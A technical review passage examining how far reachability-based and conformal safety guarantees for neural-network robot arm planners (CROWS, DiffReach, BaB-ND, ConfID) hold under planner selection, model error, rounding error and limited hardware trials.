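With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.92 for ten intervals and 0.20 for 100. From 125 intervals on, it is zero or less and guarantees nothing. The real probability is probably much higher, though the theorem does not establish how much, because neighbouring intervals involve nearly the same inputs and the network's misses will tend to cluster.

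A 99% guarantee for a plan with 100 intervals would need a smaller ε, 0.0000125, and the margin would then be the largest of the 100,000 scores. Calibrating on whole motions is more natural. The score of a motion would be the largest δ for any joint in any interval, and a margin above 99.9% of those scores would cover a new random motion from start to stop with 99.9% probability. But a trip may take up to 150 plans, and the union bound guarantees only 85% for the whole trip.

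### When the planner chooses the motion

Calibration covers motions drawn at random, but the planner searches for a motion whose predicted spheres miss every obstacle. Motions whose spheres are too small are more likely to pass this test.

As an invented example, suppose a tight scene offers 10,000 possible motions, of which 100 are safe and pass the test. In line with the theorem, the predicted spheres are too small to contain the arm for 80 motions, or 0.8%. If ten of those 80 would hit an obstacle but still pass the test, 110 motions pass and 9% of them are unsafe. The real figure is probably far lower, since most spheres that are too small will be only slightly too small. Still, the 99.2% probability for random motions does not carry over to the motions that the planner selects. The proof by Kwon and colleagues does not account for this selection. It multiplies the probability that the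 spheres contain the arm by the probability that they are clear of obstacles, and sets the latter to 1.

The collision counts do not show whether the guarantee holds. CROWS had no collisions in 314 simulated scenes, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1% per trip. A sphere can also be too small without causing a collision, because the spheres extend beyond the arm's surface in most places. To test the guarantee directly, researchers could fix the margins, run the planner in new scenes and count how often the exact spheres stick out of the enlarged ones for the motions the planner chose.

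Kwon and colleagues also ran CROWS on a real arm. The arm reached its goals without a collision, but they do not report the number of runs.

An engineer can restore the full guarantee by running an exact check on the motion the optimizer selects. The network would guide the search, and SPARROWS would then compute the true spheres for that motion. If any sphere touched an obstacle, the arm would carry out the braking manoeuvre it already has in reserve. SPARROWS is fast enough that checking a single motion should fit within the half second allowed. The conformal margin would then affect only how often the check fails.

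This remedy requires an exact method to check against, which exists for a rigid arm's geometry but not for a soft finger or a pushed object whose true behaviour nobody can compute. In those cases, the calibration data have to come from measurements, and engineers need methods that still work when the planner leaves the measured conditions. A 2026 paper by Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou attempts this by using conformal prediction to plan safely outside the training data.

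### DiffReach: reachable sets as a penalty

DiffReach, the tool from *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, instead uses a network to predict how a scene will change. DiffReach then computes a proven over-approximation of everything the network could predict from slightly different starting states. The resulting sets contain all of the network's predictions, so they need no conformal margin to cover errors in them.

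The planner draws many random action sequences and runs the network on each one. It also computes the reachable set at every step, with all the sequences processed in parallel on a graphics processor. It then looks for a sequence with a low value of

task cost + C × max(0, −G)

where G measures how well the reachable sets meet a safety condition and is negative if they violate it. G can describe the clearance from an unsafe region or a limit on the sets' size. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, measures the new state and plans again. If time allows, the planner first refines its best sequence by following gradients towards smaller reachable sets.

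The safety condition is therefore a penalty, so the planner can choose a plan that violates it. Suppose one plan has a task cost of 10 and stays clear of the unsafe region, while another has a task cost of 4 but its reachable set enters the region by 2 cm. If C is 1 per centimetre, the second plan scores 6 and the planner chooses it, but if C is 5, it scores 14 and the planner chooses the first. If every sampled plan violates the condition, the planner still returns one of them. An engineer could add a final test that rejects any plan with a negative G, but the robot would then need a safe alternative, such as ARMTD's braking manoeuvre.

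*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compared two sampling planners for a simulated car on a track with random disturbances. The planner with reachable sets crashed 26 times, while the one without them crashed 141 times. In 25 of the 26 crashes, the car started very close to the edge of the track and the planner never sampled a safe action, probably because none existed. The planner with reachable sets also drove faster laps, so caution does not always slow a robot down. However, it had the advantage of a correct limit on the disturbances, which may be hard to obtain for a real machine.

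DiffReach's sets cover uncertainty about the state at the start of a plan but not disturbances during it, which the planner handles by measuring the state and planning again. The guarantee also applies only to the learned model. Shen and Chou suggest enlarging the sets by a calibrated bound on the model's error, for instance from conformal prediction. The planner's choice of motions would create the same difficulty for that bound as it does for CROWS.

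### DiffReach's trials in simulation and on a Kuka arm

Shen and Chou tested the planner on two tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target without entering an unsafe region, and flying a quadrotor around a sphere. They compared three combinations of planner and network:

- a planner with reachable sets, using networks trained to have small sets
- an ordinary planner, using the same specially trained networks
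- an ordinary planner, using ordinary networks

The trials covered each combination without disturbances, with small ones and with large ones. The planner allowed for errors of up to 0.05 for the block and 0.3 for the quadrotor. The low-level controllers had smaller limits of 0.015 and 0.1, respectively.

Shen and Chou plot the success rates but don't give exact figures. With no disturbance or a small one, the three combinations succeeded about equally often. With large disturbances, the planner with reachable sets did best on both tasks. The ordinary planner with ordinary networks did much worse than it had with small or no disturbances, especially on the quadrotor.

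The best and worst combinations differ in their networks as well as in whether they plan with reachable sets, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the sets. Training a network to have small reachable sets also makes it less sensitive to errors in its input, which could help an ordinary planner. Comparing the two combinations that share the same networks is fairer. A fourth combination, with reachable sets but ordinary networks, would have shown whether the sets help without special training. It might have done badly, since large sets can make every plan look unsafe.

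In one failed run, the ordinary planner with an ordinary network placed the pusher so close to the block that it accidentally knocked the block off course, and the robot could not recover. A reachable set that allows for error in the pusher's position would have included this contact, provided the network had learned how contact affects the block. This is hard to learn because the block behaves differently the moment the pusher touches it. Shen and Chou list contact among the problems that remain difficult for their method.

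The planner was also tested on the pushing task with a real Kuka iiwa arm. It produced about ten plans per second, or five with gradient refinement, and the arm moved the block to its target. The paper describes this evaluation as qualitative and reports no success rate. The run shows that the reachable sets can be computed fast enough for planning on a physical arm, at least for a small network and a scene with five state variables.

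### BaB-ND: verification methods used for search

*BaB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also plans with learned models of objects, but it uses bounds on the network to find better plans rather than safer ones. A verifier has to show that every input in a set gives an acceptable output, whereas a planner only has to find one good sequence of actions and can evaluate any sequence by running the model.

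If a pusher's action has two components and the plan has 20 steps, the planner has to choose 40 numbers. Random sampling covers such a large space poorly, and following gradients can lead to a plan that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. BaB-ND therefore applies branch and bound to the action sequences. In each region of the space, it samples sequences to find low values of the predicted objective and estimates a lower bound on that objective with a modified form of CROWN. It then concentrates on splitting the most promising regions.

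With correct lower bounds, the planner would never discard the best plan. But CROWN's bounds become very loose when a program chains the same network 20 times, so the planner could discard almost nothing. Shen and colleagues therefore stop CROWN's backward calculation early and replace each neuron's proven range with the range seen in the samples. They state that planning does not require a strictly sound bound.

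The shortcut can discard a good plan. Suppose the cost in some region is 3 − 2·ReLU(z) and z can reach 1, so the lowest cost is 1. If the largest z among the samples is 0.8, the estimated lowest cost is 1.4. A planner that has found a plan with a cost of 1.2 elsewhere would then discard this region, although it contains a better plan.

BaB-ND does not certify that its plan is safe, or that it is optimal or close to optimal. It treats the starting state as exactly known, so it computes no reachable set for an uncertain state, and it represents obstacles as a cost. The user can rely on the predicted cost of the chosen plan, because BaB-ND computes it by running the model on that plan.

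It works well as a search method. On an artificial cost function with 100 variables, each with 16 local minima, two of them global, it found a global minimum for at least 98 of the variables. Shen and colleagues then tested it on four manipulation tasks: pushing a block around obstacles, fitting two L-shaped objects together, placing a rope in a slot and moving one object out of a cluster. Its plans generally had lower predicted costs than those of two established sampling methods, although all three did about equally well on the rope task. It also did better than the sampling methods when a real robot carried out the plans.

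The BaB-ND paper also compares its planner with mixed-integer programming, an exact method that can prove a plan optimal for the model. In 36 simplified pushing problems, the exact method found the best plan in six and a worse one in three, and it found no plan within 300 seconds in the other 27. BaB-ND handled networks with more than 500,000 parameters over 20 steps. For models of that size, giving up the proof of optimality seems reasonable because a slightly worse plan is usually still useful, but giving up a proof of safety would be harder to justify.

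Better search can make model errors more harmful. Suppose 1,000 plans would all leave a block 5 cm from its target, and the model predicts this distance with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 cm. The plan with the best prediction will appear to leave the block only about 1.8 cm away, because the search selects the plan whose distance is most underestimated. Shen and colleagues describe the same weakness, noting that the model may predict that a push reaches the target when the real push overshoots it. They propose planning methods that allow for model errors, which requires first knowing how large those errors are on the physical machine.

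## Evidence about physical arms: model error, arithmetic and hardware runs

A certified reachable set contains every output a network can produce, but the arm can go where the network did not predict. For the two-joint benchmark, the published numbers are enough to find hand positions that the arm can reach but the certified set leaves out.

### Where the certified box misses the arm

Xiang and colleagues (2020) proved that the arm network's outputs stay within a box when both joint angles are between 60° and 120°. Their paper gives no link lengths, but lengths of 10 and 7 fit the box well, so the calculations below assume them. The table compares the box with the range of the arm's formula over the same angles.

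| Edge | Certified box | Arm formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest x | −12.03 | −12.00 |
| Highest x | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| Lowest y | 2.84 | 2.60 |
| Highest y | 14.89 | 14.80 |

The box extends slightly past the arm's range on two sides and falls short of it on the other two. With both joints at 60°, the hand is at

x = 10 cos 60° + 7 cos 120° = 1.50

and with both at 120°, it is at

y = 10 sin 120° + 7 sin 240° = 2.60

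The proof is still correct. It shows that the network predicts an x of at most 1.12 for the first posture, so the prediction is wrong by at least 0.38. For the second posture, the error in y is at least 0.24. On an arm 1 m long, these errors would be about 22 mm and 14 mm. Both postures are in the buffer zone, where the network had no training data.

The gap does not depend on the guessed link lengths. For any lengths l1 and l2, the first posture gives x = 0.5(l1 − l2) and the second gives y = 0.866(l1 − l2). The first position is inside the box only if l1 − l2 is at most 2.23, and the second only if it is at least 3.28. No arm can meet both conditions, so the network must be wrong by at least 0.33 at one of the two postures. This assumes only that the benchmark uses the standard formula for a two-joint arm.

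With lengths of 10 and 7, the real hand stays within the benchmark's safety limits, which allow x up to 3 and y down to 1. The network's error would matter if there were a wall at x = 1.3. The safety test would return "safe" because the box ends at x = 1.12, but the hand could still hit the wall. A looser box might have contained both positions by luck. Better verifiers remove this accidental margin, so engineers who use them have more reason to measure the model error.

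### Adding a margin for model error

Let F be the network and G the function that gives the hand's true position. If each coordinate of F is within E of the same coordinate of G for every input in the input set, then enlarging the certified box by E on every side makes it contain every position the hand can reach with those inputs.

The hard part is finding an E that holds for all inputs, since an engineer can compare F with G at only finitely many of them. A grid solves this if both functions have a known limit on their steepness:

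1. Choose grid points so that every input is within r of one of them in each joint angle.
2. Compute the error at each grid point and call the largest one e.
3. Find a constant LF such that no coordinate of the network's output changes by more than LF × r when each angle changes by at most r. Find the corresponding constant LG for the arm.

Now take any input and its nearest grid point. Moving from the input to the grid point changes each coordinate of the network's output by at most LF × r. At the grid point, the network and the arm differ by at most e. Moving back to the input changes the arm's position by at most LG × r. So a valid margin is

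E = e + (LF + LG) × r

For the assumed arm, LG is 24. Turning the shoulder moves the hand along a circle of radius at most 17, and turning the elbow moves it along a circle of radius 7, so no coordinate changes by more than 17r + 7r = 24r. For the network, Xiang and colleagues prove that the constant γ from their interval propagation theorem is a valid LF.

The certified box is at least 1.84 units inside the benchmark's safety limits on every side, so any error bound E up to 1.84 is small enough. Suppose, using invented values, that the largest error on the grid is 0.5 and the network's constant is 50. Then 74r can be at most 1.34, which allows r = 0.018 radians and requires a 29 by 29 grid. That is 841 points, close to the 729 cells used in the original safety proof. A more demanding task that required 74r to stay below 0.1 would need about 150,000 points for two joints, or 3 × 10^15 for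 six joints at the same spacing.

The formula is pessimistic because it adds the two constants, which allows for the network's output and the hand moving in opposite directions. If the model is good, they move almost together, so a verifier that can bound the difference F − G directly, such as α,β-CROWN, should give a smaller E.

Planners such as ARMTD work directly from a rigid arm's formula, so the margin is worth computing for a rigid arm only if the network is needed for another reason, for example because it is part of a larger learned system.

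The kinematic formula also differs from the physical arm. In the calibration study by Lu and colleagues, the tool position computed from the manufacturer's parameters was off by up to 3.07 mm for one industrial arm. A guarantee about the physical arm needs a second margin for this error. The team measured 1,500 poses, but as with the first margin, the error could be larger between the measured points.

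### Arms without a trusted formula

The derivation uses G to compute the errors at the grid points and to bound the errors between them. A soft arm has no accurate formula, so both steps must rely on measurements.

The first step is possible but slow. At ten seconds per measurement, 841 postures take 2.3 hours and 150,000 take 17 days, by which time a soft robot may have weakened with use. The measuring instrument's error also adds to e.

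The second step is harder because measurements cannot prove a limit on steepness. Physical knowledge can help. For example, a finger that does not stretch cannot move its tip farther than its length allows. Otherwise, LG is an assumption, and the guarantee depends on it.

A single function G may not exist for a soft arm. The shape of the tendon-driven fingers in SOFTMAP depends partly on their earlier movements, so one command can lead to several positions. E then has to cover the whole spread of positions, and the engineer has to measure each posture after different movements.

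Models of motion over time can also make an error at every step. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* lists modelling error among the reasons for allowing an uncertain starting state, but this may not cover errors that accumulate. Suppose a block's starting position is uncertain by ±5 mm and the model underestimates its motion by 1 mm per step. If the predicted set moves without growing, a block that starts at the centre leaves the set on the sixth step, and one that starts at the front edge leaves it on the first. The planner limits the accumulated error by measuring the block again after a few steps, but the model needs a disturbance at every step to cover the error.

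### Reachset conformance

Liu and Althoff (2018), in *Reachset Conformance of Forward Dynamic Models for the Formal Analysis of Robots*, point out that no model reproduces a real robot's behaviour exactly. An engineer can account for the error by adding disturbances to the model that are just large enough for its reachable sets to contain all the recorded behaviour. The model is then reachset-conformant with respect to the recordings.

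Suppose a model predicts the angle of a joint, and the real joint is off by 0.02°, 0.05° and 0.04° after one, two and three steps. Let the model include an unknown disturbance of up to a degrees per step. After k steps, the disturbances can add up to ka, so the sets contain the recorded angles if

a ≥ 0.02, 2a ≥ 0.05 and 3a ≥ 0.04

The smallest solution is a = 0.025.

Reachset conformance only requires each angle in this example to lie in the set for its own time step. Trace conformance is stricter and requires one sequence of disturbances that reproduces the whole recording. The joint's deviation changes by 0.02°, then 0.03°, then −0.01°, so a has to be 0.03 for trace conformance. Reachset conformance is enough to prove that an arm stays out of a fixed region. Trace conformance also allows proofs about the order of events, such as that a gripper opens only after the arm has stopped.

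Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, present a method called ConfID that does this for models with many variables:

1. The engineer supplies a model and a list of places where uncertainty may enter, such as the motor torques, the motion or the sensor readings.
2. The program runs the model on the commands from each recording and computes how far the recorded outputs deviate from the predictions.
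3. It finds the smallest disturbance limits that can explain all the deviations. It uses a linear approximation of the model, which makes this a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.
4. It adds a further allowance for the error of the linear approximation.

The method accepts any model with continuous second derivatives. A tanh network qualifies, but a ReLU network does not.

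On a simulated quadrotor, the trace-conformant models had sets only 1% wider than the reachset-conformant ones. A stricter version, which must also reproduce the recorded states, made the sets 67% wider.

### How well the limits hold for new motions

The fitted model contains every recording by construction, so the useful question is how often it contains a new one. Lützow and colleagues prove that, if the new recording comes from the same random source as the old ones, the average probability is at least

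1 − d/(n + 1)

where n is the number of recordings and d is the number of disturbance limits the program has to fit. The result does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

For the two-joint benchmark, this gives an alternative to the grid. An engineer could measure the hand at 1,000 random postures and fit one error limit for x and one for y. With d = 2, the limits would hold for at least 99.8% of new postures on average. This needs no steepness constants, but it covers most postures instead of all of them. If all the measurements came from the working zone, the 99.8% would not apply to the two corner postures, where the limits could be far too small.

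The team tested ConfID on recordings from a KUKA KR300, a six-joint industrial arm. The model used the standard rigid-arm equations, with added terms for friction and the device that compensates for the arm's weight. Each recording covered five steps of 0.1 seconds. The program fitted seven disturbance limits to 200 recordings, which guarantees an average coverage of 96.5%. In 50 repetitions with 100 new recordings each, the trace-conformant models reproduced about 98% of the new data. Fitting took about a second.

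Coverage can be high on average but low for an unlucky choice of recordings, so the paper also gives a formula for the confidence in a single fit. For 200 recordings and seven limits, the confidence is about 88% that the model covers at least 95% of new recordings, and over 99.9% that it covers at least 90%. Using every recording for the fit makes coverage more reliable. On the simulated quadrotor, ConfID covered at least 90% of new cases in all 50 repetitions, while a version that set some recordings aside for conformal calibration covered less than 90% in up to 12 of them.

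This is good evidence that the method works on data from a real arm, but 98% is not high for a safety guarantee. At that rate, about two of the 120 half-second periods in a minute of work would fall outside the model. Many of these misses may be tiny, since the test counted as a miss any recording that the model could not reproduce almost exactly.

The test was also easier than real use. The new recordings were random excerpts from the same 34 trajectories as the old ones, so the arm repeated the same motions. Lützow and colleagues smoothed the data and state that the guarantees refer to the smoothed signals, which leave out fast vibrations. The outputs were joint angles, so the sets do not include link bending.

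### Beyond the recorded behaviour

The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change, as Lützow and colleagues acknowledge. An arm that carried 50 kg in every recording may leave its reachable sets when it carries 150 kg. A worn gear or a colder workshop could have the same effect.

A planner can also change the conditions through the motions it chooses. CROWS's conformal margins have the same problem. The engineer can record motions the planner has chosen, but must record new ones after changing the planner or the tasks.

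Software can check the model while the arm works by comparing each measurement with the predicted set. A measurement outside the set proves that the model is wrong, and the arm can then brake. This check catches slow changes such as wear quite well. It is less useful for sudden changes, because the arm has already left the set by the time the software detects them.

More uncertainty in the model also makes the sets harder to compute. In the KUKA model, friction changes steeply when a joint reverses direction, which sometimes made the allowance for linearization error grow without limit. Lützow and colleagues left out uncertainty in the motor torques because it would have had the same effect. A conformant model can therefore be correct but too loose for planning.

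Contact is harder to model because the arm's behaviour changes abruptly when it touches something. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, use a model that switches between linear equations, with uncertainty in the motion and in the switching. They fit all the parameters and uncertainties together so that the reachable sets enclose every previous measurement. They tested the method on two three-joint robots and report that it greatly reduces the testing an industrial application needs. They were the first to produce such models for contact tasks.

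### Rounding error

The proofs in the earlier sections apply to networks computed in exact arithmetic. A robot's computer rounds most results, so the order of operations can affect the outcome. For example, a computer working from left to right in double precision evaluates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 as 0 and 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 as 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding can make verifiers wrong. They developed an efficient search for inputs that violate a property a verifier has supposedly proved. They also constructed networks that cause another type of verifier to give wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must account for rounding in both its own calculations and the network's.

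Even if a verifier accounts for its own rounding and bounds the exact network correctly, it can still fail to bound the network that runs on a real computer, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks with a hidden switch that depends on the precision or the order of the operations. A sum like the one above could serve as such a switch, since it is 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 on some computers. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Running the verifier in higher precision does not help, because the deployed network still runs in ordinary precision.

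For an ordinary arm network, rounding matters much less than model error. In single precision, each operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10^−8. With five neurons and weights of moderate size, the total rounding error in the hand's position should be around a ten-thousandth of a unit, or 0.006 mm on an arm 1 m long. The benchmark network's model error of 0.38 units is thousands of times larger. An engineer who trained the network also has little reason to expect a hidden switch in it, though someone who downloads a network from a stranger might have more.

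Controllers that choose from a list of actions are more sensitive to rounding, which can change the robot's choice when two actions have almost equal scores. Under CARRL's rule, this hardly affects the guaranteed reward because the two lower bounds are almost equal, but the robot may move differently than in simulation.

There are several remedies:

- The engineer can add a margin for rounding. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic gives a valid bound on the deployed output if the engineer knows which order of operations produces the extreme values.
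- The robot's software can always use the same order of operations. *TAO* (2025) notes that making large networks reproducible in this way takes considerable engineering and slows them down. A small arm network can run on a single processor core, where a fixed order is easy to arrange.
- The network can use fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers with a fixed number of decimal or binary places. Szász and colleagues mention it as a promising alternative because the rounding error then has a known limit.

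*TAO* accepts a result if each operation is within a set tolerance. Some of these tolerances are proven limits and others come from measured errors, so passing the check is not always a proof.

### Runs on real arms

Hardware runs test the whole system, including the sensors, the motors and any errors nobody modeled. Published runs of reachability-based planners are encouraging but give little idea of how often the planners fail.

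Holmes and colleagues ran ARMTD on a real Fetch arm, using six of its seven joints. The tasks resembled two of their hard simulated scenes. In one, the arm moves from below a table to above it, and in the other, it moves from one set of shelves to another. They also put a box, a vase and a quadrotor in front of the moving arm, which replanned and continued without crashing. They call these runs demonstrations and do not report how many there were.

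ARMTD's safety proof does not cover obstacles that appear suddenly, because the arm may be unable to stop in time if one appears on a path the planner has already approved. The runs show that the planner can react quickly, but the lack of crashes also depended on where and when the obstacles appeared.

Other conditions made the runs easier. A motion-capture system tracked the added obstacles, so the planner did not have to find them in camera images. The planner also treated each link as a cylinder with a 14.6 cm radius. Where a link is thinner than that, the extra space can absorb small tracking errors, which ARMTD's sets do not account for. Holmes and colleagues had not yet tested the planner around people.

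CROWS's run on a real arm and DiffReach's block-pushing run on a Kuka arm were also demonstrations, again without a reported number of runs. Without this number, a lack of collisions is weak evidence about the collision rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten runs without a collision would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26% per run, and showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 such runs.

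Researchers could learn more from each run by recording whether the arm stayed inside its predicted sets. A minute of motion contains 6,000 of ARMTD's 0.01-second intervals, and each could reveal an error in the model or the tracking, though neighbouring intervals are too similar to count as independent tests. An arm can leave its set many times without hitting anything, so this check would reveal problems long before a collision did. The KUKA test by Lützow and colleagues made a similar measurement, but on recorded motions and without a planner or obstacles.
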